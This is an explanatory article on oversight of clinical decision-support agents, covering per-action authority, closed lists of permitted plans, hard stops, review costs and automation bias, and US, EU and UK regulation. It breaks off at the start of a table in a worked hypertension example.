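# Clinical decision-support agents: safe choice of care plans under clinician oversight

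## What clinical agents decide and why oversight is hard

A clinical agent is software that pursues a goal in one patient's care over several steps, choosing each step based on what it has learned about the patient. The goal might be to keep someone's blood pressure in range, find the cause of chest pain, or renew a prescription. Researchers have built software to support clinical decisions since the 1970s, but for most of that time it only advised, by warning of a drug interaction, estimating a risk, or listing treatments for a doctor to choose from. An agent can also order the next test, read the result and change the treatment. If its operators allow it, it can do all this before a clinician checks any of it.

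### Pathways, plans and agents

A care pathway is the usual sequence of tests, decisions and treatments for a condition. For suspected asthma, the sequence is roughly a history and breathing tests, then a trial of an inhaled drug, then a check on whether the drug helped. Professional bodies mostly write pathways for a typical patient with a single condition. A care plan is the set of steps that a clinician or an agent chooses for a particular patient, often by adapting one or more pathways.

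*From decision support systems to autonomous agents*, a 2014 symposium paper by John Fox and Omar Khan, illustrates plan selection with an invented patient. Annie Boddie is an elderly woman with diabetes and high blood pressure who has started to have trouble breathing. Her doctor hesitates to use the standard pathway because it may not be effective or safe in someone with several conditions, and turns to a planning service. Its software finds a formal version of the British asthma guideline, checks that it is current and comes from a good source, and searches it for drugs that would clash with her other treatment. It finds no problem and begins to guide the doctor through the guideline. If, going beyond Fox and Khan's story, the inhaler did nothing and a blood test pointed to heart failure, the plan would have to change, which is plan revision.

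Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe a hypothetical case in which revision is continuous. Warfarin, a drug against blood clots, works safely only within a narrow range, so patients on it need regular blood tests. A monitoring agent would read each result, compare it with the target range, look at the trend, and search for a cause such as a new medicine or missed doses. It would then alert a clinician, with an urgency that depends on the value. Dinc and Ardic require a human to consent before any dose changes; without that requirement, the same software would be treating the patient.

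The word "agent" is a poor guide to whether such a condition is in place. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States and found no shared definition of "agentic"; answers varied by profession. The safety question to ask about a product is how much authority it has, meaning which actions it may take without a clinician's approval. Two products called agents can differ completely in this respect.

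### Three ways to arrive at a plan

The oldest method is the encoded guideline. Clinicians and programmers rewrite a guideline as explicit steps and if-then rules that software can execute, and the agent applies them to the patient's data. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics, used such rules, as does CREDO, the decision-support platform that Fox's group built on a formal language called PROforma. A clinician who doubts a recommendation can read the rule behind it. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, describes the early systems as transparent but brittle, because people had to write and maintain all the knowledge by hand. If the rule writers did not foresee a patient's situation, the agent recommends either no plan or the wrong one.

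Reinforcement learning replaces the written rules with a policy, which maps each state a patient can be in to an action. Software can learn a policy for a game by trial and error over millions of rounds, but nobody can experiment on patients like that, so developers use old records. Each record supplies a series of states (vital signs, laboratory results), the treatments that clinicians gave, and an outcome such as survival, which the developers convert into a numerical reward. The algorithm estimates which action in each state leads to the highest total future reward, and the policy picks that action. The AI Clinician, a research system from 2018, learned in this way to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method is limited because the policy can pick only from actions that the developers listed in advance, and because the estimates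 depend on what clinicians happened to do. A drug can look harmful if clinicians gave it mainly to the sickest patients, and the records hold hardly any evidence about treatments that clinicians almost never tried.

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Because it can only write, developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools in a loop. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a search of the patient's record or a drug database, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes its next step. Fan and colleagues describe a cancer agent of this type, in which GPT-4 could search the medical literature, consult a database of cancer mutations and use image models to read tumour slides. On 20 realistic cases, the agent mostly chose suitable tools and made far more accurate decisions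 than GPT-4 alone. AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, is also built around a language model. Agents like these can take on cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but they can also carry an early mistake into later steps. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an experiment on medical systems that chain several agents together. Components that rarely produced false information on their own did so at rates approaching 14% when chained, because earlier errors left later components with gaps to fill.

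Many systems combine these methods. For example, a language model may draft a plan that a fixed rule then blocks. Fan and colleagues find older rule-based checks reused in newer agents.

### The flick of a switch

When Fox and Khan wrote, the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London had used a version of CREDO at its meetings for about four years. The software displayed treatment options with the arguments for and against each, and the team decided. But the designers of PROforma also meant it to allow autonomous operation. Fox and Khan point out that, with little more than a "flick of a switch", the software could carry out any decision, action or plan in its knowledge base without supervision. If a plan is precise enough for software to recommend the next step, the software can usually carry out that step too.

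The rest of their argument is economic. Cancer care takes up a large share of every health budget, and a team meeting occupies many highly paid specialists. If evidence showed that software could plan care safely without them, using it that way would save a lot of money, and the pressure to do so would grow. They end by suggesting that unsupervised agents "may be economically irresistible". They cite automatic landing as a precedent, since the idea once seemed outrageous and passengers now take it for granted.

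Fox and Khan's argument depends heavily on their expectation that the pressure will follow evidence of safety. But a hospital can count the hours it saves in the first month, while evidence about rare harms takes far longer to gather, so the pressure may well come first. Their paper also includes a small example of a safeguard being dropped before deployment. The symptom checker on the NHS Choices website ran on PROforma and could have shown the public the reasons for its advice, but its designers left them out. Fox and Khan acknowledge practical grounds for this, since many users would not want the detail and supplying it costs money.

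Some of the pressure they predicted is now visible. Utah lets companies test medical AI under temporary waivers of its rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's page on its first such agreement for prescription renewals, lists a lighter workload for clinicians among the hoped-for benefits. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded Doctronic, looks forward to doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today.

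Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude from their interviews that healthcare agents still work under near-total human oversight because of safety, regulation and liability. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American prescribers whether an AI should prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or lower for every kind of new prescription and reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions. The respondents volunteered through mailing lists and have a professional stake in the answer, but that is unlikely to explain such lopsided opposition. The switch therefore involves more than Fox and Khan's phrase suggests, because an agent needs access to the ordering system, legal permission, and a clinician or company willing to answer for it.

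A few systems have moved from advising to deciding, each on a narrow task. Software that detects diabetic eye disease in primary care has made that diagnosis autonomously since about 2018, but it answers one fixed question and doesn't plan care. In a trial, an algorithm called daGOAT analysed laboratory data and prescribed a drug against graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. Physicians could veto its prescriptions. LaRocco and colleagues know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, and they report that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared no such service. Utah has gone furthest in ordinary practice, with an agent that handles renewals of about 190 medicines. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every refill, though the company expected those reviews to end soon. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial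 Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that in October the state added pilots for first prescriptions of acne treatments and for pelvic floor therapy plans. Research is not far ahead of practice. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) examined 49 studies of language-model agents and found treatment planning and prescription missing from about 59% of them.

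### What review costs and what it catches

Every minute a clinician spends checking an agent's plans reduces the time the agent saves. Suppose a clinician needs *t* minutes to handle a case unaided and *r* minutes to review the agent's plan, and reviews a random fraction *f* of the plans before they take effect. The agent then saves an average of *t* − *fr* minutes per case. If a share *p* of its plans would cause harm and clinicians catch a share *c* of the harmful plans they review, the share of plans that harm a patient is *p*(1 − *fc*).

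An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between saving clinicians' time and catching harmful plans. Suppose clinicians would need five minutes for each of 1,000 cases without the agent, about 83 hours in all, and ten of the agent's plans are harmful. A careful review takes four minutes per case and catches 70% of the harmful plans, while a hurried one takes one minute and catches 20%.

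| Review | Clinician hours saved | Harmful plans that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, every plan | 17 | 3 |
| Careful, one plan in ten | 77 | 9.3 |
| Hurried, every plan | 67 | 8 |

The bottom row is the treacherous one. On paper a clinician has approved every plan, and most of the harm gets through anyway.

*c* has to be measured, and there is reason to think it drops as agents improve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. A clinician who has just approved two hundred sound plans has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. Agents also give the reviewer more to check than older software did. Dinc and Ardic note that a predictive model gives a single output, whereas an agent starts a sequence of actions that can last for hours. The final plan may look sensible and still depend on an out-of-date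 allergy list that the agent retrieved near the start. Checking each step would catch this, but it would take almost as much effort as doing the work oneself.

LaRocco and colleagues want agents to halt and refer a case whenever their confidence is low, which would focus clinicians' time on the plans most likely to be wrong. This works only if the agents' confidence is accurate. Language models tend to be overconfident, and agents would not refer the mistakes they make with high confidence.

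An agent can also cause harm that no check of its plan would reveal. In its objection to automated renewals, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. Each renewal can be correct according to the patient's record, but the patient loses a chance for a doctor to reconsider the drug, and an error count will not include that loss.

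Clinicians and hospitals keep review for legal reasons as well as safety. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues observe that under American malpractice law, physicians bear responsibility both when they follow harmful advice from software and when they ignore helpful advice. LaRocco and colleagues fear an arrangement in which the agent acts, a clinician signs, and the signature mainly determines who is blamed. Signing off in this way takes up the clinician's time and may not protect anyone.

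### Before, after or during

Oversight can come at three points, and each has its own price.

Under approval before action, a clinician must accept a plan before it reaches the patient or the pharmacy. This can stop even the first harmful dose, and Dinc and Ardic want explicit approval for all high-impact decisions. But it takes a clinician's time on every case, and treatment waits until someone is free. A veto is weaker because the plan goes ahead unless someone objects, so a busy clinician lets it through instead of delaying it.

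In review after action, a clinician examines a decision that has already taken effect. Treatment doesn't wait for the review, and the clinician can review decisions in batches or check only a sample. The review protects the patient only when harm develops slowly enough to reverse. A phone call can usually undo a poor choice of acne cream, but not a blood thinner given to someone who is already bleeding. Review after action is more useful for measuring how often the agent goes wrong, which protects later patients.

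In live supervision, a clinician watches the agent work and can stop it immediately. This suits tasks that unfold over minutes, such as adjusting an infusion or talking with a patient. It also takes the most clinician time, because one clinician has to watch throughout, and their attention may wander when nothing happens. Stopping the agent may not end the problem, because the clinician must then take over a half-finished plan and work out what the agent has already done.

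One agent can work under different forms of oversight for different actions. The warfarin agent might need approval for each dose change, while a nurse reviews a sample of its reminder messages once a week.

Deciding which choices the agent may make alone is the first task in making it safe. The next tasks are writing plans that a clinician can check, finding the hazards, designing and testing the review, and explaining the agent's choices to the reviewer. Developers can then build the safety case for deployment, reduce review in stages as evidence comes in, and share their plans and incident reports.

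## Deciding which choices the agent may make alone

Many accounts of autonomy assign one level to a whole system. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) does this for products that help manage high blood pressure in its report on a workshop it held in November 2025. At level 1, a device displays trends in a patient's readings and the clinician decides what to do. At level 2, software recommends a change of medicine, which a clinician must approve. At level 3, the software tells patients to change their dose according to an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only when a patient crosses a safety threshold. At level 4, the software starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician involved. PHTI puts most products on the market at level 1 or 2 and describes level 4 as hypothetical.

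These levels are useful for comparing products, but they are too coarse for deciding what one product may do. An agent might order a blood test for a patient, renew one drug and raise the dose of another. A needless blood test is far less dangerous than a wrong dose, but if one level covers every choice, either the test has to wait for a clinician's approval or the agent can change the dose without it.

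Safety at the lower levels is doubtful evidence of safety at the higher ones. PHTI argues that evidence is building for levels 3 and 4, and cites randomised trials in which level 1 and 2 tools managed medicines safely. But a clinician makes or approves every change at levels 1 and 2, so some of the safety may have come from clinicians rejecting bad recommendations. Unless the researchers counted those rejections, the trials can't show how the software would perform alone.

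The alternative is to set authority separately for each action. Recent reviews recommend this in general terms, but someone still has to decide where the bounds go. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes agents that carry out or propose actions "within permitted scopes" and can pass cases to clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) calls for bounded permissions, an audit trail, recovery from errors and escalation to humans.

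### Four tests for each action

Whether the agent may make a choice alone depends mostly on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how soon someone would notice it, and whether the agent has the facts it needs.

Severity should be judged by the worst plausible error. Most wrong doses of a blood-pressure drug cause no serious harm, but some make an elderly person faint on the stairs.

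Reversibility and time to notice should be judged together. Suppose an error does lasting harm after *h* days, someone notices it after *n* days, and correcting it takes another *k* days. Review after action protects the patient only if *n* + *k* < *h*. ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drug, can raise blood potassium over the first week or two, and very high potassium can stop the heart. If the agent orders a blood test for day seven and a clinician reads the result the next day, there is usually time to act. Monthly review of a sample of cases is too slow. Whether the agent may prescribe the drug alone can therefore depend on the planned follow-up, and a developer can sometimes justify giving an agent more authority by arranging faster detection.

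Whether an agent may act alone should depend partly on whether it has the facts it needs, because missing facts make errors more likely. Several high blood pressure readings at home may mean that the drug is too weak, that the patient has stopped taking the tablets, or that the cuff is too small. Raising the dose is right only in the first case, and the medical record rarely shows which case applies. An agent may have enough information to renew a drug for a patient who had blood tests last month, but far too little for one whose last tests were three years ago. So the agent must be authorized to take an action only under stated conditions, which the software checks each time.

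Averaging the four tests into a score would be a mistake. The other answers hardly matter if the worst error is trivial. If an error could kill the patient within hours, the agent needs a clinician's approval even when the record looks complete, because the record could still be wrong.

Withholding authority from the agent also harms patients. PHTI reports that about 120 million American adults have high blood pressure and that only one in four has it under control. The workshop's participants wanted evaluators to compare agents with the care patients actually receive, since only about half of patients get the care that guidelines recommend. Some participants were technology developers and investors, who would gain from a lower standard, but the point is sound. If a dose increase waits three weeks for approval, the patient has high blood pressure for three more weeks. But high blood pressure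 does its damage over years, so that delay matters much less than it would in sepsis, and a hospital can shorten the wait for approval without removing the approval requirement.

### High blood pressure, action by action

The table applies the four tests to five actions the agent might take for an adult with an established diagnosis who measures blood pressure at home. The agent can read the patient's record, exchange messages with the patient and place orders. The table is illustrative, and a hospital's clinicians would have to set the exact limits.

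| Action | Form of oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order a blood test | Agent alone; a clinician reviews a sample afterwards | A needless test does little harm, and the record usually shows whether one is due. The serious error is a result that nobody reads, so each order must name a reader. |
| Renew a drug at the same dose | Agent alone for listed drugs, if recent readings and blood results are in range; a clinician reviews a sample afterwards and reassesses the patient every year | The patient already tolerates the drug, and most errors do harm slowly. The yearly reassessment catches treatment that has become outdated. |
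| Change a dose | Approval before action | Fainting, kidney injury or high potassium can follow within days. The agent often can't tell a weak drug from missed tablets. |
| Start a drug | Approval before action | A severe allergic reaction can come within hours, and the record may omit a pregnancy or an earlier reaction. |
| Stop a drug | Approval before action; a suspected emergency goes to a clinician at once | Stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, and the drug may also be treating another condition. |

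The last row requires approval for stopping a drug because a sudden stop can be dangerous. Many people take beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for angina as well as blood pressure, and stopping them suddenly can bring on a heart attack. Stopping clonidine abruptly can make blood pressure rebound sharply. But an ACE inhibitor occasionally makes the tongue and throat swell, and then waiting for approval could be fatal. The agent should tell that patient to take no more of the drug and call an ambulance, and should alert a clinician at the same time.

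The dose row is the most debatable. PHTI's level 3 would let the agent change doses alone under an approved algorithm, which is defensible because the steps are standard and home readings soon show the effect. The main objection is that patients may miss tablets. Pharmacy records of regular collection would help, though a patient can collect tablets without taking them. A hospital might eventually let the agent make single-step dose changes alone for patients with good collection records, once it knows how often clinicians reject the changes the agent proposes.

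As for renewals, the table goes further than most of the prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey would accept.

Actions can also combine in ways that a row-by-row table does not cover. Declining to renew a drug in effect stops it, so the stricter rule for stopping should apply. Switching drugs is a stop and a start. If a hospital later lets the agent raise doses by one step, three permitted steps could take a patient from the lowest dose to the highest without any clinician noticing. The limits therefore need to cover the total change since a clinician last looked at the case.

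The earlier example of 1,000 cases can illustrate how much the table might help. A hurried review of every plan saved 67 of the clinicians' 83 hours, but eight of the ten harmful plans got through. Now suppose that 800 of the cases are tests and renewals and 200 are dose changes, starts and stops, and that eight of the ten harmful plans are among the 200. If clinicians review only those 200, but carefully, they spend about 13 hours and catch 5.6 of the harmful plans on average. This saves more time than the hurried review (70 hours) and lets fewer harmful plans through (4.4). But if the harmful plans are spread evenly across the cases, only two are among the 200, and 8.6 get through. The benefit depends on whether most of the harmful plans involve actions that clinicians still approve, and a hospital can learn this only by counting errors separately for each action.

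### Closed lists and hard stops

A closed list of permitted plans makes such a table enforceable. Each entry names the drug, the dose, the patients who may have it, the facts that must be on record and the follow-up. The agent proposes a plan, and a separate, ordinary program checks it against the list before any order goes out. The program sends any plan that isn't on the list to a clinician. A list of forbidden plans would instead let through any plan its writers failed to think of.

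Closed lists also let people check plans in advance. With five drugs at three doses each, there are 1,023 possible regimens of one or more drugs. Allowing at most three drugs at a time leaves 375. Two of the five might be an ACE inhibitor and an angiotensin receptor blocker, which doctors avoid combining because together they strain the kidneys. Ruling out that pair leaves 285. A small panel of clinicians can review 285 regimens one at a time, but couldn't review everything a language model might write.

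Several existing systems work within such limits. Utah's agreements restrict each agent to a stated scope, and g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that takes a patient's history, is not allowed to give individual advice.

A plan can be on the list and still not suit a particular patient. The AI Clinician also chose from a fixed set of actions, but that didn't make its choices right for a given person. Closed lists also tend to leave out people with several conditions, like Fox and Khan's invented patient with diabetes and breathing trouble, because few standard plans fit them, so most of the time saved comes from simple cases. Some participants in PHTI's workshop wanted to begin with low-risk patients, while others thought the benefit lay with those who have complex needs or little access to care. A closed list favours low-risk patients, at least at first. That seems right while evidence is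 limited, provided the hospital spends some of the time it saves on the patients the list excludes.

A hard stop is a fixed condition that makes the agent halt and pass the case to a clinician. For the blood-pressure agent, the stops might include a reading above 180/120, chest pain, fainting, potassium above 5.5 mmol/L, a possible pregnancy, or conflicting information from two sources about which drugs the patient takes. The check should run outside the language model so that it works even when the model is confidently wrong. Hard stops catch some of the cases that referral on low confidence misses, but they can respond only to recorded information, so they will miss a pregnancy that nobody has mentioned.

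Designers also have to specify what happens after the agent halts. If it halts during a renewal, the patient may run out of tablets, which for clonidine is the danger the table is meant to prevent. A short bridging supply may be safer than none, and the closed list can include it. The rule also needs a named recipient and a time limit for a reply, because without them a hard stop leaves the patient without help from either the agent or a clinician.

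Too many hard stops defeat the purpose of letting the agent make some choices alone. If an agent has eight independent stops and each fires in 3% of cases, about 22% of all cases go to a clinician. PHTI's participants proposed safety limits that tighten when harm increases and become more targeted as developers learn how a tool fails. This is compatible with hard stops if people make the changes between versions and the agent cannot relax its own limits.

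### When American law treats the software as a device

American law leaves prescribing largely to the states, which is why Doctronic needed an agreement with Utah. Federal law asks a separate question, whether the software is a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of that category. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a software function is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

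1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

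The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January, makes a small correction to the 6 January version. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

Whether an agent counts as a device depends largely on the data it analyses. A single blood-pressure or laboratory glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. An agent that reads occasional clinic measurements is less likely to count as a device than one that follows a stream of sensor readings, and home measurements lie somewhere between.

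Under the guidance, software should generally offer options rather than issue a directive. But where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option, provided it meets the other conditions. In one example, software assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single recommended care pathway, which a clinician then reviews. The same kind of software remains a device under active FDA oversight when used for acute back pain after an injury, where a patient may need treatment immediately.

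For clinical oversight, the condition about independent review matters most. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including missing data. In one of the guidance's examples, software that offers treatment options for kidney failure meets the condition because it names the guidelines behind the options and shows how the patient matches their criteria. In another, software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram does not meet it, even though its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because the clinician cannot see enough about its inputs, how independent its validation data were, or which variables drove the recommendation.

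The software also fails if the decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure.

An agent that advises patients directly falls outside the exemption because the statute covers only recommendations to professionals. The guidance gives the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal, which is a device because its user is not a professional and the decision is urgent. An agent that acts on its own also falls outside the exemption. If it renews a prescription and sends it to the pharmacy, it has replaced the clinician's judgement, and no clinician has reviewed the basis for the renewal before the patient gets the drug. The guidance does not discuss such agents by name, but this conclusion follows from its account of the third and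 fourth conditions, and would hold even if a clinician reviewed the renewal afterwards. Agents that count as devices are still allowed, but their developers generally have to meet the FDA's requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale.

One product can combine device and non-device functions, and the FDA has a separate policy for assessing the device functions. This fits the approach in the table. For example, looking up the hypertension guideline for a doctor may be exempt, but telling the patient to take a higher dose is not.

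The exemption is seriously limited as a safeguard because it depends on what the maker intends and discloses. A clinician who has everything needed for an independent review can still approve each plan in ten seconds. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the condition, but it does not set a minimum share of bad recommendations that clinicians must catch.

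### The European duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act instead requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Those overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state", which is the difficulty with a half-finished renewal.

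Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so oversight of a blood test can differ from oversight of a new drug. It does not require approval before every action. Medical systems have no equivalent of the article's rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, which generally requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it.

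The great majority of medical AI products will count as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI is high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside this category.

The duty is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and the date for the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for use by public authorities, which may well include those in public hospitals,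 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Developers have some incentive to launch before August 2028, but those who keep replacing the underlying language model may find it hard to argue that the design is unchanged.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. No official standard yet defines effective oversight of a high-risk system, so hospitals that buy agents now will have to define it themselves.

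The AI Act applies alongside the EU's medical-device regulations. Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations wanted a single route through device law and that the European Parliament proposed a change along those lines, but the final compromise rejected it. Instead, the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. That seems unlikely to remove Article 14, which covers human oversight, because the device regulations require risk control and usable design but have no article on oversight.

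In a separate reform, the Commission proposed simpler device regulations in December 2025. Under that proposal, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December. Even after a favourable vote, the Parliament would still have to negotiate with the member states, so a developer planning for 2028 can't yet be sure which law will contain its oversight duties.

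### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. In Great Britain, medical software is regulated under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on EU directives that the EU has since replaced. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency generally treats decision support software as a device if it calculates or reasons about a patient, but not if it only displays reference information. Unlike the US, Britain has no broad exemption for advice whose basis a clinician can review. Much of this software has been in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The government announced in 2022 that it would move much of it into higher classes, so developers should check the class again before launch.

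Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations, so the British government has a reason to track the Commission's reform. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* notes that the proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

Prescribing law sets a firmer limit than device law. Only certain health professionals may prescribe prescription-only medicines in the UK, and software is not among them. An agent could prepare a renewal, a dose change or a new prescription, but a human prescriber would have to authorise it. The renewal row of the table would need adapting. NHS prescribers can authorise up to a year of repeat supplies at a time, and an agent could manage the timing of those supplies while the prescriber stays responsible for the drug. The NHS's clinical safety standards also apply.

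### Who answers for a plan

A clinician who approves a plan before the agent acts on it puts their name on the plan and tends to become liable for it. Participants in PHTI's workshop listed uncertainty about liability among the main obstacles to adoption. LaRocco and colleagues fear, with good reason, that clinicians' signatures could serve mainly to determine who is blamed.

A clinician's review of a plan can prevent harm only if the clinician has enough time to examine the plan, enough information to judge it and the power to change it. The hospital controls the time and much of the power, and the developer controls most of the information. If they provide too little, the clinician catches few errors but still signs the plan. If a patient is then harmed, the record shows that a professional approved the plan, and the clinician takes the blame for a review that the hospital and the developer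 made ineffective. This gives the hospital and the developer less reason to improve the review.

Doctronic's co-founder hopes that doctors will take on thousands more patients. If one doctor is responsible for 5,000 people who each need four renewals a year, a careful review of four minutes per renewal takes about 1,333 hours, or 33 working weeks of 40 hours. At one minute each, the 20,000 renewals take a little over eight weeks. A hospital that sets aside only eight weeks for this work is therefore choosing hurried review, even if its policy requires careful review.

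A doctor's power to reject the agent's choice is harder to measure. A doctor may have a reject button but be unable to use it in practice, for example because each rejection requires a written justification or because no appointment is available to see the patient.

European law deals with this only in part. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of Article 14, criticises the uneven split of responsibility between providers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. The provider must enable the reviewer to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is difficult to enforce. The analysis also finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 does require deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, and to support them. A court might read "support" as including enough time,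 but the Act doesn't specify how much.

Defenders of clinical sign-off reply that somebody has to be accountable. An injured patient needs a person who can explain what happened and correct the treatment. A regulator can suspend a doctor's licence but has no comparable power over software. If no one is responsible for answering for the agent, the developer can blame the hospital's data, the hospital can blame the developer's model, and an investigation may never establish why the agent chose the plan. A person who expects to answer for the agent also has a strong reason to stop it when something looks wrong.

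This reply is right that a named person must be accountable, but it doesn't follow that this must be whoever clicks "approve". For actions the agent takes alone, a medical director could be accountable for the closed list, the hard stops and the sampling of cases, and have the power to suspend the agent. The hospital and the developer would be liable for harm caused by their own staffing and design choices. The director can change the conditions that produce errors, which a doctor with a queue of 200 renewals cannot, so this arrangement does more than shift the blame to someone more senior, even though the director will never see most of the plans.

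When an action needs approval, the clinician who signs should still be accountable for a careless decision, provided the hospital gave them enough time to review the action. The agent's log can record how long each review took and how often the clinician changed the plan. If the hospital can't give clinicians enough time to review every dose change the agent proposes, it should have the agent propose fewer.

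## Writing care plans that an agent can choose and a clinician can check

How long a careful review takes depends partly on the form of the plan. Suppose an agent sends a doctor a paragraph recommending a higher dose. The doctor has to look up the blood results, think of the alternatives and guess why the agent rejected them. The review goes faster if the agent lists the facts it used, the options it considered and the rule it used to choose. Since the 1990s researchers have designed formal languages for writing plans in this way, and a guideline written in one is called a computable guideline.

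### Plans, decisions, actions and enquiries

Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996), in *PROforma*, introduced the language that CREDO later used. An older notation, the Arden syntax, held medical knowledge as separate rules, each linking one situation to one response. That is enough for a drug warning but not for a course of cancer treatment that lasts months. PROforma represents a guideline as a network of tasks, and there are only four types:

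- A **plan** is a set of tasks that together serve a clinical aim, usually in a fixed order. Plans can contain smaller plans, such as six cycles of chemotherapy.
- A **decision** is a choice between options, such as two kinds of operation.
- An **action** is something that happens outside the software, such as an injection.
- An **enquiry** obtains a piece of information, such as a laboratory result, from a person or a database.

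Guideline writers first draw the network as a diagram, then fill in a template for each task. The template can include preconditions, which must be true before the task starts. A whole protocol can also have abort conditions, which end it early.

In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) used these parts to build a system for high blood pressure. Community pharmacists measured patients' blood pressure, and the software advised when each patient should come back and whether a GP should change the treatment. In the system's diagram, an arrow runs from the decision about urgent referral to the referral itself. The arrow means only that the decision has to finish before the referral can start. The referral's precondition determines whether the referral happens.

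The template for a decision lists the options, called candidates, the arguments for and against each, and any information the decision requires. An argument is a condition, such as a history of gout, that counts only if it is true of the patient. In the simplest scheme, a candidate's net support is the number of arguments for it minus the number against it. A commitment rule sets when the software may settle on a candidate. Some decisions run continuously in the background. Fox and colleagues describe a guideline for acute asthma in which two such decisions, called "watchdogs", monitored the patient's record for hazards while the main pathway went ahead.

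*The syntax and semantics of the PROforma guideline modeling language* (Sutton and Fox, 2003) defines precisely how a guideline's state changes as it runs. It also lists what an outside party, either a clinician at a screen or another program, may do to a running guideline, including changing data and making decisions. This is the technical basis of the "flick of a switch" that Fox and Khan described. For the autonomous use of PROforma, Fox and Khan cite *Safe and Sound*, a 2000 book by Fox and Subrata Das. Because the outside party can be a program, a hospital that wants approval before action should write that requirement into the plan, for example as a precondition that a named clinician has accepted the dose.

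### An example with high blood pressure and diabetes

This example is invented, and its thresholds are illustrative. A 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes 5 mg of ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, every day. Her home blood pressure averages 149/91 over a week, and her target is 135/85. She has some protein in her urine, an early sign of kidney damage. She once had gout, and her ankles swell a little in the evenings.

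Under the plan, the decision can't go ahead until the agent has recent readings, potassium and kidney results from the past three months, and the patient's confirmation that she takes her tablets. Her potassium is 4.9 mmol/L, near the top of the normal range. The agent then compares three options: raising the dose of ramipril, adding amlodipine (which relaxes the arteries) and adding indapamide (a diuretic, which makes the kidneys pass more salt and water).

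| Candidate | Arguments for | Arguments against | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
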